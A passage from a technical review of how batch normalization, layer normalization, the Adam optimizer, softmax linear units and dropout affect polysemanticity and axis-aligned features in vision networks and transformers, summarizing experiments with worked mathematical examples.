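Batch normalization often improves generalization, which might also explain part of its effect on robustness to the removal of units. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that generalized best were more robust to unit removal than the five that generalized worst.

In the 2018 ablation experiments, Zhou, Sun and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classifies 365 types of scene, and its accuracy stayed about the same. For each unit, they measured the largest drop in accuracy on any single class when that unit was removed. With batch normalization, these drops were smaller and varied less between units across the convolutional layers, so individual classes depended less on individual units. This is consistent with the loss of detectors in the same architecture, but either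 rotated or redundant features could explain it.

### Deeper networks with more detectors

Zhou and colleagues used network dissection to rank five architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalization, whereas the original VGG and AlexNet do not. This suggests that batch normalization does not always greatly reduce the number of detectors.

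These networks differ in many other ways, notably depth. The ResNet had 152 layers and the DenseNet 161, compared with 16 for VGG and 8 for AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures seem more interpretable, and that higher layers have more detectors for objects and scenes.

The last layers also differ in width. Morcos and colleagues studied a 50-layer ResNet and list 2,048 output channels for its final blocks, eight times as many as in AlexNet's conv5. They warn that some networks may have higher counts of concept detectors simply because they have more units.

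Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by increasing conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with an average over image positions and a single output layer. Accuracy on Places365 fell by half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Increasing conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more unique detectors. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes.

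Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units changes the ranking and puts VGG first. This would be consistent with batch normalization reducing the share of units that match a concept, but the ratio is also biased against wide layers. If a layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units and the number of unique detectors stays constant, the ratio falls by 63%, even if normalization doesn't change. Neither the count nor the ratio allows a fair comparison between a ResNet and a VGG network.

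The ranking shows that a network with batch normalization can have many detectors, but not whether a ResNet would have even more without it. VGG-16 would be a good network for testing the effect of batch normalization because it has versions with and without it at the same depth and width.

Later studies of complete models also don't establish how batch normalization affects polysemanticity. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in state-of-the-art models, but says that how to train better disentangled models is an open problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how well people could predict the responses of single units in nine ImageNet models. These models differ in width, depth and other design choices, so a difference between two of them can't be attributed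 to normalization alone.

Anyone who repeats the AlexNet comparison with a limited number of human ratings will have to choose between rating more units and collecting more ratings for each unit. In a pilot study with 80 units of the vision model DINOv2, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that rating more units improved the estimate of a model's overall interpretability faster.

### The whitening explanation

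Bau and colleagues suggest that detectors are lost because batch normalization "whitens" each layer's activations, which evens out differences in scale and lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. The result might then resemble the random rotation of conv5 that removed 80% of its unique detectors.

Batch normalization gives each channel a variance of one but, unlike true whitening, leaves correlations between channels in place, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, point out. Suppose two channels have standard deviations of 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance matrix changes as follows:

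$$\begin{pmatrix}4&5.4\\5.4&9\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{batch norm}}\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}4&5.4\\5.4&9\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{whitening}}\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitened activations remain white after any rotation $Q$, because $QIQ^{\top}=I$, so whitening treats all rotated versions of a layer alike. Batch normalization does not, because rotation can change the variances it sets to 1. Rotating the batch-normalized activations in this example by 45 degrees gives variances of 1.9 and 0.1.

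In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) measured the correlations between channels after a batch normalization layer and found that they were still relatively strong.

The explanation's premise is therefore wrong for standard batch normalization, but its conclusion could still be right. One can rewrite the trained network without batch normalization, so the method doesn't change which codes the network can represent. It might still make mixed units easier for gradient descent to reach, for example by giving all channels a similar scale, but the AlexNet comparison did not test this conjecture.

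A ReLU usually follows batch normalization, and rotating activations before a ReLU changes what the layer can pass on. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested such rotations in a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. In the earlier AlexNet test, retraining made up for a random rotation, but that rotation came after the ReLU and lost no information.

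Random rotations therefore hurt performance, at least when the earlier layers cannot adapt. But more than one set of axes can work well. Brown and colleagues also trained networks from different random starts and paired units across networks to make their activations as similar as possible. The correlation between paired units was nearly the same in wide and narrow networks, and in all but the narrowest it was lower than between two untrained networks. Different runs can therefore reach similar accuracy with different units. Batch normalization might favour units that match fewer labelled concepts even without a random rotation.

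Batch normalization could also remove detectors by switching units off. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the scales $\gamma_i$ and shifts $\beta_i$ of ResNets, leaving all other weights at their random initial values. Sufficiently deep networks still reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in part by disabling about a third of the random features. A disabled unit cannot detect anything, so if ordinary training also disabled units this way, it would lower the number of detectors without rotating any features. However, the results on class selectivity suggest otherwise, because there the dead units appeared in networks without batch normalization.

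### An experiment to test for rotation

If batch normalization only rotates features away from the unit axes, the right rotation should recover the missing detectors. To test this, one could train several AlexNets with batch normalization and several without, using the same data, learning rate and number of steps. One could then search for the rotation of each network's conv5 that makes its axes most interpretable, and count unique detectors before and after applying it.

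Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, developed a suitable search method. It rests on the observation that an image patch usually shows only one of several mutually exclusive concepts, such as a car, a plane or the sky. The method looks for perpendicular directions $w_i$ and thresholds $b_i$ such that, at each image position with activation vector $h$, only a few of the detectors

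$$w_i\cdot h-b_i>0$$

are on. It needs no concept labels during the search, and network dissection can label the directions afterwards. In the last layer of several common networks, the new axes were more interpretable than the original units.

Since the search improves ordinary networks too, an increase in detectors after rotation would prove little by itself. The informative quantity is the gap between the two groups:

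- If the gap disappears, the networks with batch normalization had the same concepts on rotated axes.
- If it remains, they probably represent fewer of the labelled concepts, or represent them in directions that overlap. The method cannot find overlapping directions because it requires them to be perpendicular.

The search might also fail to find the best rotation. One could check this by applying a known random rotation to a network without batch normalization and seeing whether the search recovers the lost detectors.

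A third group of networks could use true whitening. If freedom to rotate is what destroys detectors, whitening should destroy more of them than batch normalization does. The covariance matrix determines the whitening transform only up to a rotation, so the choice of method matters. The standard choice, PCA whitening, uses the directions of greatest variance as new axes and orders them by variance. Huang and colleagues found that when two variances are close, their order can change from one mini-batch to the next, which swaps the corresponding units. A four-layer network with PCA whitening learned almost nothing about handwritten digits. ZCA whitening avoids this problem by rotating the result back toward the original axes, and the network trained faster with it than without whitening.

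Even ZCA whitening mixes correlated channels. In the example above, after both channels are scaled to a variance of one, ZCA replaces the first with 1.94 times itself minus 1.22 times the second. If each channel originally carried a single feature, both would now respond to two. A drop in detectors under whitening could therefore come from this mixing rather than from greater freedom to rotate during training.

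### Concept whitening

Concept whitening uses the freedom to rotate whitened activations to put chosen concepts on chosen units. Chen and colleagues replace one batch normalization layer with two operations. The first whitens the activation vector $z$, using its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over the mini-batch:

$$\psi(z)=W(z-\mu),\qquad W^{\top}W=\Sigma^{-1}.$$

The second multiplies the result by $Q^{\top}$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix. Each of the $k$ chosen concepts has its own set of example images, $X_j$. Training selects the columns $q_j$ of $Q$ so that the examples of concept $j$ activate unit $j$ as strongly as possible on average:

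$$\max_Q\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}q_j^{\top}\psi(z(x))\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Q^{\top}Q=I .$$

Suppose the average whitened activation is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ for airplanes and $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ for beds, with the first unit assigned to airplanes and the second to beds. Without a rotation, each unit's average activation for its assigned concept is 0.6. Using these two vectors as the columns of $Q$ raises both averages to 1 and makes each unit's average response to the other concept zero. If the two vectors were not perpendicular, no rotation could make both of those responses to the other concept zero.

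Training alternates between two objectives. The network learns its usual classification task while $Q$ stays fixed, and after every 20 mini-batches the method updates $Q$ using the concept images, which can come from a different dataset. The update formula keeps $Q$ orthogonal. In a convolutional layer, the method applies the same whitening and rotation at every image position, and reduces each unit's activation map to a single number for the concept objective.

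Chen and colleagues started from trained networks, swapped in the new layer and trained them for one more pass through Places365. The concepts came from 80 object categories in MS COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts.

| Network | Accuracy with batch normalization | Accuracy with concept whitening |
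|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

So a network can adapt to a new set of axes with almost no loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the results on random rotations in CIFAR-10 networks, because here the rotation was learned, it affected one layer, and the layers before it could adapt too.

Concept whitening separated the concepts much better than batch normalization did. In a ResNet-18 with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between activations of images from different concepts was 0.05 with concept whitening and about 0.74 with batch normalization. Chen and colleagues also trained a batch-normalized network with an additional loss for classifying the concepts from individual units. The similarity was still about 0.74, so training on the concepts was not enough to make their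 directions perpendicular.

They also tested how well a single unit ranks images of its concept above images of the other 79 concepts. Units with concept whitening generally did better than the best unit of a standard network. What a unit detects still depends on its depth. When they applied the method to the 16th layer, the ten images that most activated the "airplane" unit all showed airplanes. When they applied it to the second layer, the top ten images mostly showed white or gray objects on a blue background.

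These tests don't establish that the units are monosemantic. A unit could rank airplanes above all 79 other concepts and still respond to some texture that none of the concept images contain. The method aligns only the chosen concepts, three or seven at a time in these experiments, and its objective doesn't specify what the layer's other units should detect. It also can't remove superposition, because a layer has no more perpendicular directions than units.

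Whitening can also be too strict. Airplanes and sky often appear together, so a layer that represents both accurately should have correlated units for them. Chen and colleagues suggest a looser version that would allow correlations within groups of related concepts and remove them only between groups.

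## Layer normalization and the optimizer in transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers that use layer normalization or a close variant, RMSNorm, instead of batch normalization. Two sets of units matter here: the coordinates of the residual stream, which carry information from layer to layer, and the hidden units of the MLP layers, which are what researchers usually call neurons. An MLP layer reads the stream through one weight matrix, applies an elementwise nonlinearity and adds the result back through a second matrix.

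The MLP's nonlinearity gives its hidden units a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, but in most models each layer normalizes the stream before using it as input. If normalization favoured the stream's coordinate axes, it could cause features to align with individual axes.

### Layer normalization under rotation

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$ to each coordinate.

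The division does not depend on the axes. If a vector $x$ has $d$ coordinates with a mean of zero, its standard deviation is $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. A rotation $Q$ preserves length, so

$$\frac{\sqrt d\;Qx}{\|Qx\|}=Q\,\frac{\sqrt d\;x}{\|x\|}.$$

Rotating a vector before dividing it by its length gives the same result as rotating it afterward. The division still narrows the choice of basis. Without normalization, the network could absorb any invertible change of basis into its weights. Normalization leaves only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling free, because stretching one coordinate changes a vector's length.

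Subtracting the mean does depend on the axes, because it removes the component of $x$ along the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. For example, it turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives $(1.41,\,0)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41,\,2.83)$, and subtracting the mean then leaves $(-0.71,\,0.71)$. But the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ makes the same angle with every axis, 88.4 degrees in a stream with 1,280 coordinates, and the other 1,279 dimensions can still rotate freely. Subtracting the mean therefore does little to align features with single coordinates.

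RMSNorm leaves out this step and the shift:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}} .$$

The gain $\gamma_i$ acts on each coordinate separately, but the next weight matrix $W$ can absorb it, along with any shift. If $y$ is the normalized vector before gain and shift, then

$$W(\gamma\odot y+\beta)=\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,y+W\beta ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With gains of 2 and 0.5, a row $(1,\,4)$ of $W$ becomes $(2,\,2)$. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that neighbouring layers can absorb the mean subtraction as well, which makes layer normalization and RMSNorm equivalent in a trained model.

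Once the gains are absorbed, one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the network's output. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm. The rotation multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ and every matrix that reads from it by $R^{\top}$. An MLP layer then computes $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rx=W_{\text{in}}x$, so its neurons keep the same activations and are no more or less polysemantic. The rotation can still change how polysemantic the stream's own coordinates are.

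During training, the gains are separate parameters with one value per coordinate, so they can still affect which solution the network reaches. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how well a separate scale and shift for each coordinate could undo two changes to the residual stream of a 125-million-parameter model. The first change swapped neighbouring coordinates and flipped one sign in each pair. The relative error was higher with layer normalization (0.05) than with RMSNorm (0.002), because flipping signs changes the mean that layer normalization subtracts. The second change randomly rotated all coordinates, and the error was 0.34 with layer normalization and 0.33 with RMSNorm. A transformer could still absorb a random rotation, because the test adjusted only scales and shifts, and the next weight matrix could do the rest.

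### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that some residual stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is unexpected because the algebra suggests that the coordinates should be close to arbitrary. If a feature has a random direction among 1,280 coordinates, a typical coordinate carries about 3% of its strength ($1/\sqrt{1280}$).

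Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a test on about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 20 to 60 coordinates of a typical layer had at least one outlier, defined as an activation above 6 in absolute value. The stream's kurtosis was also far above 3.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first tests whether layer normalization causes the heavy-tailed activations, because it is the one notable operation in the forward pass that depends on the axes. (Dropout on the residual stream would also depend on them during training.) The paper replaces layer normalization with a form of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for all coordinates, so it behaves identically in every rotated basis. The model performed equally well and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed,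 so the axis dependence of layer normalization was not the cause.

The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates might help. To test this, they randomly rotated the weights of the trained RMSNorm model. The loss was about 3.02, and the rotations changed it by less than a new random seed would.

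Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when writing to the residual stream and undid it when reading from it. In the other, each read and write had its own rotation. Both reached essentially the same loss as the standard model, which is further evidence against rounding as the cause.

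| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the layers' own coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Far above 3 | Same coordinates as the stream |
| RMSNorm with one scale | Similar or slightly higher | Same coordinates as the stream |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the standard model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly heavy-tailed, mostly in early layers |

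With the shared rotation, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, not in those of the residual stream. With independent rotations, the layers had no common coordinates, and the effect almost disappeared. Both results suggest that the heavy tails come from something that acts on individual weights during training, and the remaining candidate was the optimizer, Adam. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, because a mechanism they had not identified could also be involved.

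### How Adam breaks rotation symmetry

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient $g$. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_i$, of its square, and makes the update

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

Adam gives each weight its own denominator, so a weight with consistently small gradients changes about as much per step as one with large gradients. With Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero, the first update to each weight is almost exactly $-\eta$ times the sign of its gradient.

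Suppose two weights have the gradient $(3,\,1)$. Gradient descent moves them by $-\eta(3,\,1)$, and Adam's first step is $-\eta(1,\,1)$. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into $(1.41,\,2.83)$. Gradient descent makes the same move as before, written in the new coordinates. Adam's step is $-\eta(1,\,1)$ in the new coordinates, which is $-\eta(1.41,\,0)$ in the original ones. Adam now updates only the first weight, although the rotation didn't change the loss.

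Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves a more general result for layers whose loss depends only on the product of two weight matrices. An update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient cannot respect every rotation. Adam respects only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Singh also classifies other optimizers:

- Gradient descent, with or without momentum, respects rotations. So do Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that uses one shared denominator for all weights.
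- RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor do not.

Singh tested this in small transformers trained on addition modulo 47. An attention head compares tokens through the product of two matrices, so applying the same rotation to both leaves the network's function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that initially differed only by such rotations. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that differed by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the rotated pairs' matrix products differed by 56%. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or the shared-denominator version of Adam, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs.

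This confirms that Adam's result depends on the choice of axes, but Singh did not measure whether features align with those axes. Singh also applied the rotations inside attention heads rather than to the residual stream.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the residual stream's activations rose to more than 100 during training with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. The SGD run reached the same loss, though it needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference is not a result of worse training.

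Caples and Neuhaus consider this conclusive. It is strong evidence for this model, because the outliers vanished when they changed only the optimizer. But the model was small, and SGD was the only alternative they tried. Their result also concerns the size of activations rather than their meaning. A few coordinates that are large for every input would produce high kurtosis even if they carried no information about it. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier coordinates, but they leave this and the exact mechanism in Adam to future research.

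### Normalization and the size of outliers

Elhage and colleagues ruled out the axis dependence of layer normalization as the cause of outliers, but normalization can still contribute to them. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with layer normalization, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without learned gains. Large outliers developed in all three. Removing the standard normalization layers altogether made the outliers much smaller.

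The new design scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream and normalizes only the vectors that attention uses to compare tokens. It learned as fast as the standard design, and at 1.2 billion parameters both had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.9. Because the two designs differ in several ways, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of normalization.

He and colleagues also tried SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's scaling along rotated axes, which it derives from the gradients and updates during training. They trained models with 125 million parameters and used a different formula for kurtosis, which first averages each coordinate's squared activation over all inputs. Kurtosis measured this way has a minimum of 1, when all coordinates are equally large, so the values are not comparable with 3.

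| Design | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with layer normalization | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without standard normalization | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing either the optimizer or the design reduced the outliers, and changing both nearly eliminated them. In a larger test at 7 billion parameters with AdamW, which is Adam with a modified form of weight decay, the average kurtosis exceeded 600 with normalization and stayed below 10 without it.

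He and colleagues link the effect of normalization to how similar the activation vectors of different inputs are. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\;\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^{\top}X\big)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^{\top}\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

The right-hand side is large when different inputs produce similar vectors. The left-hand side must then be large too, either because kurtosis is high or because different coordinates are correlated. In the experiments, the layers with the highest kurtosis were generally those with the most similar inputs.

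Rotating the stream leaves $XX^{\top}$ unchanged but moves weight between the two terms on the left of the equation, so the equation alone does not determine which term grows. For example, if every input produced the same vector, kurtosis would be $d$ with the vector along one axis and 1 with it spread evenly over all of them. Similar inputs make extreme outliers possible, but something else has to align them with the unit axes. Adam can do this because its updates depend on the axes, which would explain why the optimizer and the normalization both matter.

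### Alignment in trained language models

Outliers affect only some coordinates, so they don't show how well features in general line up with the residual stream's axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3. The models have 124 million to 3 billion parameters, so they are much smaller than the strongest current ones.

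For each target, such as a unit in another model or a rating of how pleasant a word's meaning is, the test finds the coordinate whose activations correlate with it most strongly on one set of inputs, then measures that correlation on new inputs. Repeating the test after a random rotation shows whether the original axes correlate with the targets better than randomly rotated axes do.

| Target | Original axes | Random rotation |
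|---|---|---|
| Units of another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human brain responses, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human brain responses, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes gave higher correlations in all 12 comparisons between models, and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. For linguistic features, their average advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense. Depending on the feature, 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed an advantage.

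De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the highest correlations. It did much better than the original axes for every model and target, so the original axes lack most of the alignment that a rotation could achieve. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

For the linguistic features, one shared rotation worked as well as a separate one for each task. This suggests that these features are largely encoded in a rotated basis, where perpendicular directions could represent them all at once. The result is little evidence for or against superposition, because the tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, which fit easily into a stream with hundreds of dimensions.

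The advantage of the original axes develops mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different random starts, at five model sizes. The average advantage was 0.003 before training, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. Most of the increase came after the first 30,000 steps.

This timing is consistent with an effect of the optimizer, and de Varda and colleagues suggest how Adam could produce it. Adam scales the updates of each weight separately, including the weights that connect MLP neurons to coordinates of the stream. If a coordinate starts receiving most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same things they do. They didn't test this by changing the optimizer, and the growth during training could also have other causes.

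Oskin uses "axis" differently, to mean the directions from which a model reads its next-token prediction. In 12-layer transformers trained with AdamW, attention's additions to the residual stream were 75 to 96 degrees away from the final prediction at every layer. This result concerns where in the stream the model computes and does not show whether features lie on single coordinates.

Two of Oskin's other experiments are more relevant to the choice of coordinates. In the first, Oskin aligned two models with different random seeds so that their prediction directions matched as well as possible. The models' directions for intermediate concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for random orientations. Training therefore does not seem to impose one shared set of intermediate directions relative to the prediction directions.

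In the second, Oskin drew a random set of perpendicular axes before training, penalized correlations between the stream's coordinates along them, and inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network. Seven of eight models trained successfully, and squared correlations were 3 to 28 times smaller along the chosen axes than along other axes. Perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. A transformer can thus adopt prescribed axes with little loss in performance, much as an image network can with concept whitening. But uncorrelated coordinates can still be polysemantic. If two independent features have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, yet each responds to both features.

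### Softmax linear units

Changes to an MLP layer can affect its neurons more directly. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual nonlinearity in transformers with one intended to favour features on single neurons:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. A neuron with a large input gets most of the total, leaving little for the others. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and a feature has strength 4. If the feature lies on one neuron, that neuron's input is 4, the other inputs are 0, and the neuron outputs 3.5. If the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, each receives an input of 2 and outputs 0.44. The two input vectors have the same length, but the first output vector is four times as long as the second.

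SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalization directly after SoLU removed this performance loss. With this change, models ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) matched ordinary models with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many parameters.

The raters, who were among the paper's authors, spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at text that activated it strongly. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model, without knowing which model a neuron came from.

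In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each type, this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, but the difference is about as large as its standard error, so it is unclear whether SoLU helps at that size.

Another 16-layer model had the extra layer normalization but not SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the other two models' shares, so the normalization may account for some of the benefit. This estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 60 neurons.

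The extra normalization creates a problem for this result. Layer normalization scales its output to a fixed length before applying gain and shift, however small the input was. In the eight-neuron example, the concentrated and spread-out features both produce a vector of length 2.83 after normalization. A spread-out feature can therefore pass through SoLU as small activations and still have its full effect on the next layer. If a feature on a single neuron is active at the same time, it increases the standard deviation, so the spread-out feature stays small.

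The normalization also cancels the denominator of the softmax, because that denominator is the same for all neurons:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))=\mathrm{LN}(x\odot e^{x}).$$

The shares therefore do not affect the next layer's input, except through the small constant that prevents division by zero. They do affect the activations the raters saw, which were taken before the normalization. SoLU may have made some features easier to find on single neurons while hiding others among weak activations.

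Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalization than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if spread-out features pass through in this way.

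"Softmax Linear Units" treats the drop in performance without layer normalization, and the recovery when it is added, as circumstantial evidence for superposition. If models need more features than they have neurons, suppressing features spread across many neurons should hurt performance, and letting them through should help. But the normalization was originally added to correct the scale of activations and make training easier, which could also explain part of the recovery.

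They later became more pessimistic about their ratings. Examining strong activations can show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active, and SoLU makes weak activations weaker. The experiment is good evidence that changing the architecture can make strong activations easier to interpret, but not that it reduces polysemanticity over a neuron's full range of activations.

### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

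Layer normalization makes a trained model harder to analyze because each component's effect on the output depends on the length of the whole residual stream vector. Heimersheim removed this dependence from GPT-2 small by replacing each token's standard deviation with a fixed average. The mean subtraction, gain and shift can stay because, combined with division by a constant, they are just a linear operation plus a shift.

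Removing normalization everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair. Heimersheim instead removed it one layer at a time and continued training in between, on about 500 million tokens in total. The final loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that received the same extra training but kept its normalization. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was 29.5% without normalization and 30.0% with it.

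*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. In the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on web text was 2.505 without normalization and 2.480 with it. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, a very small number of passages raised the average loss of the model without normalization to 130, while the median loss barely changed. Removing normalization therefore has little effect on typical text, but can greatly increase the loss on rare inputs.

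Removing layer normalization made direct logit attribution more accurate. This method estimates how much each component contributes directly to the score of the next token, and it treats normalization as fixed. Its average error for attention heads was 49% of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small and zero in the version without normalization. Attribution patching, another approximate method, did not become significantly more accurate. Baroni and colleagues also found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which earlier research had linked to regulating the model's confidence through normalization, were inactive after the removal. This means at least a few neurons have a role that depends on normalization.

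These tests concern attribution and confidence, and Heimersheim's comparison covers only loss and accuracy, so neither measures how polysemantic the neurons were before and after. Since both have published their models, one could compare the models using the number of effective features and ratings of neurons over their full range of activations.

Even if the neurons in both versions were equally polysemantic, layer normalization could still affect polysemanticity, because GPT-2 learned its features with normalization in place and the additional training was brief (300 to 800 steps in the later experiments). Baroni and colleagues expect the internals of the two versions to be similar. Testing whether normalization affects which features neurons learn would require training models from scratch with and without it. The design from He and colleagues makes this practical, because it reaches the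 same performance without the standard normalization layers. Training each version once with AdamW and once with SOAP would also separate the effect of normalization from that of the optimizer.

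## Dropout as noise and the codes that survive it

Dropout makes a layer unreliable for storing information, because any unit's activation may be set to zero during a training step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, used information theory to determine which codes preserve information despite this noise. They argue that dropout encourages redundancy, and that redundancy discourages monosemantic codes. Their first argument is strong, but a redundant code can still consist of monosemantic units.

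### The capacity of a dropout layer

In information theory, a channel takes in a signal $X$ and puts out a possibly damaged version $Y$. Its capacity is the highest mutual information between the two that any distribution of inputs allows:

$$C=\max_{P(X)} I(X;Y).$$

Without noise, a unit with 256 distinguishable values has a capacity of 8 bits.

Dropout resembles an erasure channel, which either delivers a symbol intact or replaces it with a special mark. If erasures have probability $p$, the channel keeps a fraction $1-p$ of its noiseless capacity. Dropout leaves a zero instead of a mark, and a zero might also be a genuine activation, so Marshall and Kirchner bound the capacity under dropout from above and below. Let $c$ be a unit's noiseless capacity in bits.

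- An erasure channel can imitate dropout if the receiver replaces every mark with a zero. Dropout therefore cannot have a higher capacity than the erasure channel's $(1-p)c$.
- If the unit avoids zero and uses its other $2^c-1$ values equally often, a zero always means an erasure. The mutual information is then $(1-p)\log_2(2^c-1)$, so the capacity is at least this high.

For $m$ independent units, this gives

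$$m(1-p)\log_2(2^c-1)\;\le\;C_{\text{dropout}}\;\le\;m(1-p)\,c .$$

At 8 bits and $p=0.5$, capacity is between 3.997 and 4 bits per unit, so the layer's total capacity is almost exactly $C(1-p)$, where $C=mc$ is its noiseless capacity.

The bounds are close only if units have many distinguishable values. For a one-bit unit, the lower bound is zero. *On Compression Principle and Bayesian Optimization for Neural Networks* (2020) calculates that a one-bit unit active half the time transmits 0.311 bits at $p=0.5$, rather than 0.5 bits, because an inactive unit looks the same as an erased one. Similarly, a ReLU unit that detects a rare feature outputs zero for most inputs, so less than a fraction $1-p$ of its information gets through.

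### Several dropout layers in a row

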